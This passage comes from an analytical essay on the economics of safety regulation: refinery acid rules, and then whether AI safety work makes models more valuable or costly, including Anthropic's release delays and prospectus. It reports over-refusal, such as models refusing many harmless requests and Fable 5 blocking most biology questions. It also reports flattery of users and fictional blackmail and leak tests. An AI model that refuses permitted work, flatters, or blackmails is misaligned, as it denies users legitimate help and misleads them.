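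Even at 1 in 1,000, a release in the invented example would have to kill about 3,300 people for conversion to be worth its cost to society. That is conceivable next to Torrance, but hardly at a refinery surrounded by farmland. The argument for conversion is therefore much stronger where many people live downwind, but the number of people downwind doesn't affect what the owner would pay for a new unit.

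### Rules that stop short of a switch

The city of Torrance tried to get rid of HF long before the 2015 explosion, suing Mobil, then the refinery's owner, in 1989. The settlement allowed the company to keep using HF if it could develop a safer form, and the refinery later adopted modified HF. After the explosion, the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in the Los Angeles area, considered a rule to phase out modified HF at the Torrance refinery and a nearby Valero refinery. In 2019 its board decided against a ban and accepted the refineries' offers of extra safeguards.

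Federal policy has changed with each administration. In 2017, under President Obama, EPA told refineries and some other plants to analyse safer technologies. The Trump administration removed the requirement in 2019, but EPA brought it back in a stronger form in February 2024, under President Biden. Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) explains that refineries and chemical plants would have to repeat the analysis at least every five years. Refineries with HF units would also have to assess whether the alternatives were practicable and adopt at least one protective measure.

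Instead of building a new alkylation unit, a refinery could meet this requirement with a passive safeguard, such as a blast wall, or with a combination of equipment and procedures that reduced the risk by at least as much. In estimating the rule's cost, EPA allowed $2 million to $10 million for major upgrades to an HF unit, such as better water sprays, leak detectors and systems for draining the acid in an emergency. A refinery could thus comply for a small fraction of the cost of conversion and keep using HF.

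AFPM nevertheless called the proposal "unwarranted" and "prohibitively expensive". Becht said that carrying out the assessment would cost $360 million to $1 billion per refinery. In its own breakdown, the assessment report costs only $1 million to $2 million. The rest is for building a new unit and an acid regeneration plant and demolishing the old unit, none of which the rule required. By contrast, Goldsmith asked EPA to make refineries convert within three years if their analysis found a less dangerous option, and about 20 state attorneys general wanted a more thorough analysis.

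The second Trump administration announced on March 12, 2025 that it would reconsider the rule. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), published that February, proposes dropping both the analysis for existing plants and the extra duties for refineries that use HF. The budget office, OMB, lists annual savings to industry of about $235 million to $242 million from the whole package, which also loosens rules on audits and public information.

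EPA still accepts that HF is extremely toxic and that refineries have successfully used safer alternatives. It bases its case for dropping the requirement on accident records from 2014 to 2023, when six of the 43 refineries with HF units accounted for 89% of the group's accident costs. EPA tentatively concludes that most of the 43 manage the danger well, and it would rather take enforcement action against those that have accidents.

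Ten years of accident costs are poor evidence about rare disasters, though. Even if each of the 43 refineries had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophic release every year, there would be a 65% chance of seeing none in a decade, or 430 refinery-years. The costs also don't include what would have happened if the debris at Torrance had landed a little differently. Enforcement after an accident works well when accidents are frequent and small, because regulators can then judge how careful a plant is from its record. It is much less useful when the first serious accident could kill thousands of people.

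EPA also argues that owners are in the best position to decide whether to look into alternatives. It made a similar argument in the 2022 draft of the Biden rule, that owners were best placed to judge whether the alternatives were practical. Owners know the most about what conversion would cost them, but this gives them no reason to count the risk to people who live nearby.

The proposal would still require companies to analyse safer technologies for newly built processes. For alkylation, that is where the requirement would make the least difference, because sulfuric acid costs only slightly more in a new unit and refiners have been choosing it anyway. *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, from Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes the rollback, still described it as a proposal in September 2026. Unless EPA finalizes the proposal first, refineries will have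 to comply with the 2024 requirements from May 10, 2027.

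## When safety work makes an AI product more valuable

Safety work on an AI model usually changes the product, and customers sometimes prefer the result. Some people who work on AI safety therefore hope that competition will reward this work. The evidence supports this hope when the work makes a model do what its user wants, but much less when it protects other people.

### The argument

Proponents of a negative alignment tax argue that some safety work pays for itself by making the product more valuable. A model that follows instructions, invents fewer facts and keeps to its task is both safer and easier to sell. The usual worry about the alignment tax is that a company that gives up capability for safety will lose to one that doesn't. But if a safety technique improves the product enough, even a company that cares only about profit must adopt it to keep up, so the technique spreads without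 regulation or goodwill.

In a similar argument, an "alignment windfall" is an investment that a company expects both to help align very powerful future AI and to raise its own profits within 3 to 12 months. The period is short because start-ups rarely plan much further ahead. One example is interpretability tools, which help engineers find faults by letting them examine how a model reaches its answers. Another is Elicit, an AI research assistant that splits a job such as a literature review into small steps that the user can check. Customers want this because they stake their reputations on the answers.

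Proponents don't expect companies to find every technique that makes AI both safer and more valuable on their own. Start-ups mostly make small improvements to what already works, and companies tend to keep valuable discoveries secret. Safety researchers could therefore help by looking for such techniques and publicising them.

### Training from human feedback

The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text. This teaches it only to continue text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. In RLHF, people rank several of the model's answers to the same request. A second model learns from the rankings to predict which answers people will prefer, and the developer then trains the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly.

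OpenAI used this method in 2022 to make InstructGPT from its earlier model GPT-3. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Even for the largest InstructGPT model, the extra training took less than 2% of the computing power that GPT-3 had needed. Other leading developers soon adopted the method without any regulator requiring it.

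However, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of translation and reading comprehension, although OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training text back in. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), later researchers found similar losses from RLHF and ways to reduce them, but a slight loss remained.

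Sceptics object that RLHF combines two kinds of training. Teaching a model to answer questions made it more valuable, while teaching it to refuse dangerous ones probably made it slightly less valuable. OpenAI had told the people ranking InstructGPT's answers to put helpfulness to the user first. The resulting model produced less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but more when asked to be toxic. A company could keep the helpfulness training and drop the refusal training, so the success of RLHF as a whole doesn't show that refusals make a model more valuable.

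Safety work also competes with other uses of the same money. Suppose a $10 million safety project would raise a company's income by $12 million. The project's alignment tax is negative, but if the same engineers could bring in $20 million by working on something else, a company that cares only about profit will have them do that instead.

### What safety training does to a model's abilities

The clearest measurements come from testing a model before and after safety training. Most published examples use small open-weight models, which outsiders can retrain.

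In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. In one version, each response was a short, fixed thought followed by a flat refusal. This training cut the main model's harmful answers from 60.4% of test questions to 0.8%, but its average score on three maths and science tests fell from 63.4 to 32.5. That was below the 40.8 scored by the model it was built from, which had no reasoning training. Training on responses with longer reasoning lowered the score less, but the model still answered 30.8% of the harmful questions.

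One of the models lost only about one point on the science test when trained on the longer responses. A related model had written those responses, so Huang and colleagues suspected that safety training does less harm when the examples resemble what the model would write itself. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) supports their suspicion. Rewriting the examples to suit the model improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% on one set and 21.2% on another, compared with ordinary safety training.

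Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, changed the training procedure instead. Training moves a model's parameters in many small steps. At each step, let *s* be the direction that most improves safety and *r* the direction that most improves reasoning. If the two conflict, which means that their dot product *s·r* is negative, the method replaces *s* with:

s′ = s − (s·r / |r|²) × r

This removes the part of *s* that points against *r*. If *r* points east and *s* points north-west, *s′* points north. A small step north makes the model safer and, to a first approximation, no worse at reasoning. When *s* and *r* don't conflict, the method leaves *s* unchanged.

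| Study | Model | Ability, before and after | Safety, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, flat refusals | s1.1-32B | Reasoning: 63.4 → 32.5 | Harmful answers: 60.4% → 0.8% |
| Huang and colleagues, longer reasoning | s1.1-32B | Reasoning: 63.4 → 56.3 | Harmful answers: 60.4% → 30.8% |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Maths, coding and knowledge: 65.5 → 64.8 | Safety score: 44.0 → 92.8 |
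| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Maths, coding and knowledge: 45.9 → 47.4 | Safety score: 31.0 → 82.7 |

The studies used different models and tests, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But other recent methods also reduce ability only slightly. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) reports almost no loss on seven tests of general ability. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding examples of good AI behaviour to a model's original training data had only a marginal effect on its abilities.

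Some losses in capability are still large. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), stronger alignment cut one model's score on school maths problems from 82.2 to 65.5, while its score on a test of truthfulness rose from 56.4 to 61.1. A second model lost only about two points in maths. A small average loss can also include a larger loss on a task that matters to particular customers. The 7-billion-parameter model in the table lost less than a point overall, but its score on one of the two coding tests fell from 39.8 to 33.7.

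*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of work on testing AI safety, concludes that developers should measure safety and usefulness together rather than assume that one must reduce the other. That seems right, but in most of the good results the models lost almost no capability, and where they gained any, the gains were small. Safety training would make a product more valuable overall only if customers valued the safer model enough to cover its cost.

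### Refusals

Safety training can leave a model's reasoning ability intact and still make it refuse harmless requests. In tests made up of harmless requests that look suspicious, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% before safety training and 47.7% after. Extra training on harmless requests reduced this to 22.3%, but the model's average score on two safety tests fell from 99.0 to 96.1. Ordinary customers would see fewer refusals because they send fewer suspicious-looking requests, but these figures could matter a great deal to a security company or a hospital.

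*The Alignment Veto* (2025) found a similar problem with questions about culture in 16 countries. Models trained to follow instructions refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the harmless ones. Model size made no noticeable difference. In some cases the model's internal probabilities matched the answers people had given, so it seems to have refused questions it could have answered.

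In the experiment described in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people were more satisfied with hallucinations, which are answers containing invented information, than with refusals. When the model explained its occasional refusals, average satisfaction with them rose from 1.23 to 1.91. Explanations are easy to add and clearly worth giving, but a company that considered only customer satisfaction might still train its model to make up answers instead of refusing.

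Refusals can also drive customers away. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) describes a study of how models make decisions. The researchers left Claude Opus 5.5 out of their analysis because it refused so often. On one task it refused 89% of the time when they listed a gamble before a safe option, and 1% of the time when they reversed the order. Those refusals seem to have protected nobody. Two earlier Anthropic models, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, refused nothing.

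Some developers compete by refusing less. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) scores models on 166 requests of the kind that leading models tend to refuse, and a higher score mostly means fewer refusals. Hermes 4, an open-weight model, scored 57.1, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 11.3. Hermes 4's developers wrote the test themselves and evidently expected readers to see a high score as an advantage. Even so, they gave points for refusing requests in three categories, including self-harm.

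### Safety tests that measure ability

Another argument for a negative tax is that more capable models often score better on safety tests. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely the two are related. They calculated an overall capability score for each of several dozen models from tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, then correlated it with the models' safety scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two scores ranked the models identically, and 0 that they were unrelated.

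The correlation with general capability was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises ordinary moral considerations, 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether it avoids common misconceptions, and 0.79 for MT-Bench, which rates its conversation. A developer can therefore raise all three scores by building a more capable model, without doing any safety work. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when companies present such gains as progress on safety.

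Tests of how models behave gave different results. More capable models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and avoiding this flattery. Flattery could weaken the windfall argument, because people may reward it when they rank a model's answers.

Newer studies also find that capable models aren't reliably safer:

- Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that models with more knowledge completed more customer service tasks, with a correlation of 0.60. But in 21 models, knowledge had a correlation of −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. With more models added, for a total of 40, this weakened to −0.16.
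- *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between users' ratings of a model and its tendency to avoid unsafe actions.
- *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's lives, scored Claude Opus 4.8 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm.

These comparisons suggest that competition to build the most capable model won't produce safe behaviour by itself. They can't show what safety training would do to any one model, because the models differ in many other ways. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar knowledge scores from different developers differed in safety, so a developer may be able to make its model safer without making it less capable.

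### What the buyer gains

Buyers gain most directly when safety work makes a model do what they want. A company that lets an AI agent edit its files wants the agent to follow instructions and leave unrelated files alone, and would pay for that even if it cared nothing about AI safety. Developers can expect to earn back at least some of the cost of such work if customers can see the improvement. The improvement may be hard to see when the failure is rare or the model's mistakes are convincing.

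Safety work that protects third parties can make a product less useful to its customers. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it blocked almost all questions about biology, because knowledge that is useful to biologists could also help someone cause a catastrophe. Smaller AI systems called classifiers checked each request and sent blocked ones to a less capable model. Anthropic knew that this would frustrate legitimate biologists. It set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which gave them what Anthropic calls a larger "safety margin" than at any earlier launch.

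An honest biologist gained almost nothing from this, because it protected the potential victims of somebody else's attack. The biologist might even have to pay for the refusal, since Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, including biology requests that it blocks before the model has written anything. Anthropic says this is to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Limits on using Fable 5 for AI research also angered many researchers, including safety experts who usually side with the company, according to Fortune (2026). One critic, the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, called the loss of access "appalling".

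Some buyers want safeguards that protect others. A bank doesn't want its customer service chatbot to help fraudsters, and a company that could face a lawsuit over its AI system has reason to pay for a safer one. Restraint may also help a developer's reputation and recruitment. But these benefits depend on somebody tracing the harm to the company, which is unlikely if, for example, a criminal used one of several models to plan an attack.

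Removing a capability gives the buyer even less. A school won't mind if its AI tutor can't find flaws in operating systems, but it has little reason to pay extra for that. The same model may be worthless to a security company. A developer that sells one general model to both will lose the security company's business and probably earn nothing extra from the school. Removal could still be profitable if it made the model so much cheaper to run that the savings exceeded the lost sales.

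### The Porter hypothesis

If companies overlook safety work that would pay for itself, regulation might make them find it. Michael Porter, a Harvard professor who studied business competition, made this argument about pollution in 1991 and developed it with Claas van der Linde in 1995. Pollution often consists of raw materials that a company bought and failed to use. Managers short of time and information may not notice the waste until a rule forces them to look for it, and the improvements they then make can save more than the rule costs. This argument, known as the Porter hypothesis, applies best to rules that set a target and let companies decide how to meet it.

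The standard objection, which Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney made against Porter in 1995, is that companies would already have made any profitable change. If a company has already chosen its most profitable option, a rule that takes options away can't increase its profits. Later research has generally found that environmental rules encourage innovation, but the evidence is mixed on whether that innovation covers the full cost of compliance.

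The history of RLHF fits the objection well. RLHF made models more useful, and companies adopted it quickly without being told to. If companies keep taking up profitable safety work, the safety work left undone will mostly be unprofitable.

However, the objection assumes that companies know their options. The Dutch and Greek chemical companies in the field trial did not make some changes that appeared profitable, and AI developers may miss opportunities too, since their methods are much newer. Researchers have already found much cheaper ways to train models for safety. A rule that limited harmful answers might have encouraged developers to look for them sooner.

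Porter's argument applies poorly to a dangerous ability that customers want, because such an ability earns money instead of wasting it. A rule against selling it could encourage developers to find a cheaper way to comply, but they would still lose the sales.

### Confining the cost to risky tasks

A developer may not need to apply its most expensive safety measures to everything a model does. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* (Gooen, 2026) suggests keeping them for the fewer than 1% of tasks that could lead to catastrophe. For those tasks, a company could run many extra checks or switch to a more thoroughly vetted model.

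If all tasks normally cost the same and a fraction *f* of them becomes *m* times as expensive, the total cost rises by a fraction *f* × (*m* − 1). Making 0.1% of tasks 100 times as expensive therefore adds 9.9% to the total. A developer with a slightly better model could probably afford that, but it could never charge 100 times as much for every task.

Limiting the expensive treatment to risky tasks depends on identifying them accurately. Suppose a classifier catches every risky task but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. The developer then applies the treatment to about 1.1% of all tasks, and its costs rise by 109%. The wide safety margin on Fable 5 suggests that false alarms are a serious problem in practice. An attacker could also evade the classifier by splitting a dangerous project into parts that each look harmless.

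Gooen proposes designing work so that the critical steps happen in a few places, much as companies give only a few trusted employees direct access to the bank account. He accepts that the plan would fail if risk were spread across too many tasks, though he doesn't expect this. The share of risky tasks may grow as AI improves. *AI safety tax dynamics* argues that guarding against existential risk should require little sacrifice for the first systems about as smart as humans, because they could pose such a risk in only limited ways.

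Gooen expects customers to choose expensive, reliable agents for some of their most important work. That is plausible when the customer would suffer from any mistake, as when a company moves its main database, but less so when the danger is to other people. An attacker would certainly choose the cheap agent. For tasks that endanger others, the developer would have to require the expensive agent and either charge the customer for it or spread the cost over all customers.

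Some of the tasks Gooen considers critical, such as developing and deploying frontier models, take place inside AI companies. A company could use slow, expensive checks on these tasks without inconveniencing customers, but a rival that skipped them might release its next model sooner.

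## What a withheld capability costs its developer and everyone else

A developer that withholds a capability loses the profit from selling it, and perhaps some customers who wanted it along with other products. Society's loss may be much smaller or much larger than the developer's.

### The developer's account

Suppose a developer has finished a capability and decides not to sell it. A simple formula for the private cost is:

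cost = gT + sL − B

Here g is the gross profit the capability would have earned each month, and T is the number of months until rivals match it. L is the gross profit, in today's money, that the developer expects from existing customers on everything else it sells, and s is the share of L it loses because the capability is missing. B is the value of any gain in reputation.

In a hypothetical example, a developer withholds a capability that would earn $100 million a month in profit, and its rivals are four months behind. The developer loses $400 million in profit on the capability. It also loses customers worth $400 million, or 2% of the $20 billion its existing customers are worth, but gains $100 million from a better reputation. Restraint therefore costs it $700 million.

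The first loss stops after T months, on the assumption that either competition then removes most of the profit or the developer releases the capability once a rival has done so. A developer that kept withholding it would keep losing customers, so s would rise.

The longer a developer's lead, the more months of profit it gives up by withholding a capability. But a longer lead also delays the loss of customers, who have nowhere better to go until a rival catches up.

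The result depends heavily on how existing customers change their spending. One per cent of their value is $200 million, as much as the capability would earn in two months. If restraint led them to spend 1.5% more instead of 2% less, restraint would cost the developer nothing.

The formula omits several losses because they are hard to quantify. Users report mistakes and reveal how people try to misuse a model, so a developer with fewer users learns less, including about safety. Engineers may leave for a company that releases what they build. Restraint can also take staff away from building models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to work such as alignment and security.

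Investors may also lose confidence, which is dangerous for a company that needs a lot of money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

The formula's biggest omission may be the effect on the developer's own research. A company can refuse to sell a model and still use it internally, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, without slowing its research. But if it limits internal use too, its next model will arrive later, and perhaps every model after that. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share prospectus as saying that using AI to build better AI is the core of the business plan, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. If so, limiting internal use could cost a developer far more than the lost sales in the formula.

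### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published that prospectus in October 2026, before selling shares to the public for the first time. According to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A company set up by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake can choose most of the directors. Outside shareholders who dislike restraint therefore can't vote it down, though they can sell their shares.

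Anthropic warns in its prospectus that safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors and affect revenue growth, and gives the example of a training delay to protect a model from theft (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*, 2026). The company also says such interruptions may delay revenue and harm its competitive position (Radar Digital, *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training*, 2026).

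These warnings support the idea behind the formula but don't quantify it. They are also weak evidence that the losses will be large, because investors can sue over undisclosed risks, so lawyers list almost everything. Mowshowitz suspects an opposite bias, that Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wanted to sound like a normal company. He also took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Five weeks later, Anthropic announced a unilateral delay of at least six weeks, so it apparently considered a short delay tolerable.

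A developer that restricts the use of its models may lose customers the restriction doesn't affect. Anthropic refused to allow the US military every lawful use of its models, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that other customers may now delay purchases, decide against them or ask for extra protection in their contracts, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026).

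A bank that bought Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write software had no use for autonomous weapons, but it might still avoid a supplier in a dispute with the government. Losses of this kind belong in sL, though they are weak evidence about competition because the government caused them. A federal district court ruled in August that the government's actions were retaliatory, but an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation in September.

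### Growth and its other causes

Anthropic's revenue grew very quickly in the first seven months of 2026, even though it kept Mythos Preview off general sale for almost four of them. *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, puts annualised revenue at about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $65 billion by the end of July. Anthropic might have grown faster by selling the model to everyone, but withholding it clearly didn't cripple the business.

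Growth then slowed. Revenue rose 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, after more than doubling in the second. Executives met major investors to calm their concerns about the slowdown, as The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO* describes.

Part of the pressure came from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3. It soon accounted for about 13% of the business spending on AI tracked by Ramp, an expenses platform, compared with about 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down. A week later Reuters reported, citing three sources, that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum. Anthropic declined to comment, and one source said the company was still evaluating the model's safety. Even so, the report suggests that a rival's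 release can quickly make restraint look more expensive to managers who believe in it.

Mowshowitz gives several reasons for the slower quarter. Customers disliked several of Anthropic's models and found Astra impressive, Fable had problems with data retention, and some people blamed the season. He doesn't list withheld capabilities among them.

Some customers also moved to OpenAI because it was cheaper, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about The Information's reporting. At Rippling, a software company, the share of coding work done by Anthropic's models fell from 57% in May to 18% in October, while the share done by OpenAI's rose from 16% to 52%. Replit, which makes a coding app, moved most of its AI spending to OpenAI after OpenAI offered more than 30% off a contract worth over $100 million a year. Replit had planned to stay with Anthropic, but Anthropic would not renew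 an earlier discount unless Replit committed to spending more.

These customers left for reasons other than Anthropic's restraint, but they show how easily others could leave because of it. Replit needed only a few hours of code changes to switch. Large companies may take much longer to switch, and some investors told Reuters that this kept Astra from being a serious threat. A developer that sells mainly to resellers like Replit should therefore expect a higher s than one that sells to banks.

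The business a company loses through restraint is hard to separate completely from the business it loses on price, because a company with a clearly better model can charge more for it. If it withholds that model, it has to compete with one closer to its rivals', and discounts matter more. Anthropic might have kept some of the business it lost on price if it had sold its best model to everyone, but the published figures aren't enough to determine how much.

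Anthropic has told partners that its gross margin on existing models is about 75%. At that margin, a developer needs sales of $133 million to make $100 million in gross profit. Anthropic's sales averaged $5.6 billion a month in the third quarter, so the capability in the invented example would have added about 2.4% to average monthly sales.

### The share price after the delay

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19 at an offer price of $83. When the company announced its training delay on November 30, they rose roughly 7% at the opening, according to Nolan. Parekh (2026), in a later *AI* post, cites a Reuters report that they rose about 8%, to $98.85, in early trading. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) reports that they ended the day up 15.9%, at their highest close since the listing. The closing figures imply a previous close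 of about $91.90, which makes $98.85 a rise of 7.6%, consistent with the other reports.

The delay does not explain the whole rise. The shares had fallen as low as $73.85 the week before and were already recovering before the announcement. AiSeek cites CNBC's report that Monday's double-digit gain was the second in a row.

Anthropic's shares may also have risen because of rumours that it had found a way to break widely used encryption. Reuters reported the same day that the company was planning an announcement about encryption. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, attributes most of the rise to this news. The Korean reporter 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, thinks the safety measures increased trust in the company, but also mentions bargain hunting and a wider rally in AI shares. Alphabet, which owns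 Google, rose 7.4%, perhaps as part of that rally or because investors expected Google to benefit from its rival's delay.

Even without these complications, the share price could not have revealed a cost as small as the one in the example. Anthropic's market value rose $190 billion that day, to $1.42 trillion. A loss of $700 million would have been less than 0.06% of the company's value that morning.

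The rise counts against the idea that investors saw the delay as a disaster. If they had expected Anthropic to lose its place among the leaders as a result, good news about encryption probably would not have lifted the shares to a record close. But investors already knew from the prospectus that the company had delayed training to improve security. Amodei also used the announcement to propose laws that would slow his competitors, and shareholders might welcome those laws more than the delay.

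### Does caution attract staff and customers?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that caution also brings commercial benefits. He writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect on customers. Because good researchers are scarce, a reputation that attracts them could be worth a lot.

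Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He doesn't claim that the benefits made up for these losses, and he gives no figures for the recruits or customers that Anthropic won in return. He also has an obvious interest in telling this story.

Amodei's argument also implies that the advantage is temporary. If rivals copy a responsible practice to compete for staff, that practice no longer gives staff a reason to choose Anthropic. The industry becomes safer, as Amodei wants, but B shrinks while the cost of the practice remains. To keep the advantage, a company would have to keep finding new ways to be more careful than its competitors.

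A reputation for caution is also easy to lose. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in the months before its listing, some because they thought it had pushed the industry towards AI that builds more capable AI. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on its first day of trading. Withholding some capabilities while racing to develop others may not impress the people who care most about safety.

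Business customers may trust a developer more if it delays a model to improve its alignment, but they can value a reliable supplier without wanting it to withhold any capability.

### The account for society

As in the earlier example of the flaw-finding tool, profit that moves to a rival is a transfer, so it doesn't change the total for society. That total depends on the benefit that users lose and the harm that restraint prevents, and leakage reduces both.

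Suppose a capability would be worth $1 billion to users after running costs and would do $1.5 billion of expected harm to other people. Leakage is 60%, meaning that if the developer withholds the capability, rivals supply 60% of the demand.

| | One developer holds back | All developers hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits that users lose | $400 million | $1,000 million |
| Harm avoided | $600 million | $1,500 million |
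| Net gain to society | $200 million | $500 million |

If V is the value to users, H the expected harm and λ the leakage, society's net gain from one developer holding back alone is (1 − λ) × (H − V). When the expected harm exceeds the value, leakage shrinks this gain but cannot turn it into a loss. Restraint makes society worse off at any leakage below 100% if the capability does more good than harm.

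Suppose this is the same capability that cost its developer $700 million to withhold. Society gains $200 million overall even after counting the developer's loss, so everyone else must gain a net $900 million. Rivals get new customers and potential victims escape harm, and together these gains exceed what users lose.

The calculation assumes that rivals' versions are exactly as dangerous as the developer's. If a rival's version does k times as much harm for the same use, the net gain from lone restraint becomes:

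(H − V) − λ × (kH − V)

| Harm from rivals' versions, relative to the developer's | Net gain from lone restraint |
|---|---|
| Half as much | $650 million |
| The same | $200 million |
| 1.22 times as much | About zero |
| 1.5 times as much | −$250 million |

A careful developer that withdraws may therefore do damage by sending its customers to a careless one. But if rivals' versions are half as dangerous as its own, they do more good than harm, and society is better off than if everyone held back.

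Leakage to open-weight models is especially worrying because users can remove the models' safeguards. In mid-2026 a US export restriction forced Anthropic to stop for two weeks before it could release its Mythos 5 model to a limited group. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) relays CNBC's warning that such measures may help Chinese developers, several of which publish their models' weights. A two-week interruption is probably too short to test that prediction of leakage.

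### Why profit is a poor guide

Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston explained in *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency* (1986) why a company's profit can exceed the value it adds to society. A company that enters a market takes some customers from the companies already there. It counts the profit from those customers as a gain, but for society that profit has only changed hands. This effect, known as business stealing, can lead too many companies to enter when each has to pay set-up costs and their products are much the same. When products differ, newcomers also give buyers more choice, and too few may enter.

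When a company withdraws, most of its profit from ordinary work would probably pass to its rivals, because the leading AI models are close in ability. If only that company has a particular ability, though, no rival can take over the profit from it.

Other research suggests that profit can greatly understate the value of a new technology. William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept only about 2.2% of the value of their innovations in American business outside farming between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers. Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen (2013) found that American companies' research spending took business from competitors but also produced knowledge that other companies could use. The benefit to other companies outweighed the business they lost, and society's return was at least twice the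 company's own.

Nordhaus's figure covers the whole life of an innovation, and much of the public's benefit arrives after competitors copy it and prices fall. A developer that holds back for four months delays those benefits without destroying them. Applying the figure directly to the first example would ignore this difference. It would value a capability with $400 million in profit at $18 billion to society, and so make withholding it to avoid $1,500 million of harm look like a terrible bargain. The $1,000 million in the second example could be the value of four months' use of a capability worth $3 billion a year.

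Profit is also a poor guide to harm. An AI company can't lose more than it owns, so it would pay for only a small part of the damage from a catastrophe. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover such damage.

In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) criticizes the filing for covering how AI could harm shareholders but not everyone else. He wants Anthropic to publish a second statement about risks to the public. To inform decisions about restraint, that statement would also have to estimate what the public loses when Anthropic withholds a capability.

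### Users and defenders who go without

Restraint also harms people, though they may be hard to identify. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI either "deprives humanity of benefits" or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers.

When a developer withholds a capability, users go without it if nobody else supplies it, and authoritarian governments gain an advantage if they or their companies supply it. The more one of these costs applies to a single capability, the less the other does, though both could matter for AI as a whole.

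Withholding a capability can also hurt defenders. Amodei expects AI to be among the best tools for protecting people against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. According to Parekh, Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and its models found a large share of them. An organisation without such a model would presumably have missed many of these issues, and an attacker might have found them.

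This can reverse the result of the social account. Suppose releasing the capability would let defenders prevent $600 million of harm from other attacks, a benefit not already counted in its value to users. The net harm from release falls from $1,500 million to $900 million, which is less than the $1,000 million benefit. Restraint by one developer alone now costs society $40 million, and restraint by everyone costs $100 million.

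The case for giving defenders a capability is strongest when attackers will soon have it anyway, because a few months' head start would let defenders repair flaws before anyone exploits them. If leakage is low, attackers go without the capability too, and defenders need it less. General release may not help defenders much in either case, because attackers get the capability on the same day and organisations often install fixes slowly. A developer can also give defenders access without selling to everyone, so defenders' needs are a better argument against withholding a capability completely than against restricting who can use it.

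### The value of waiting

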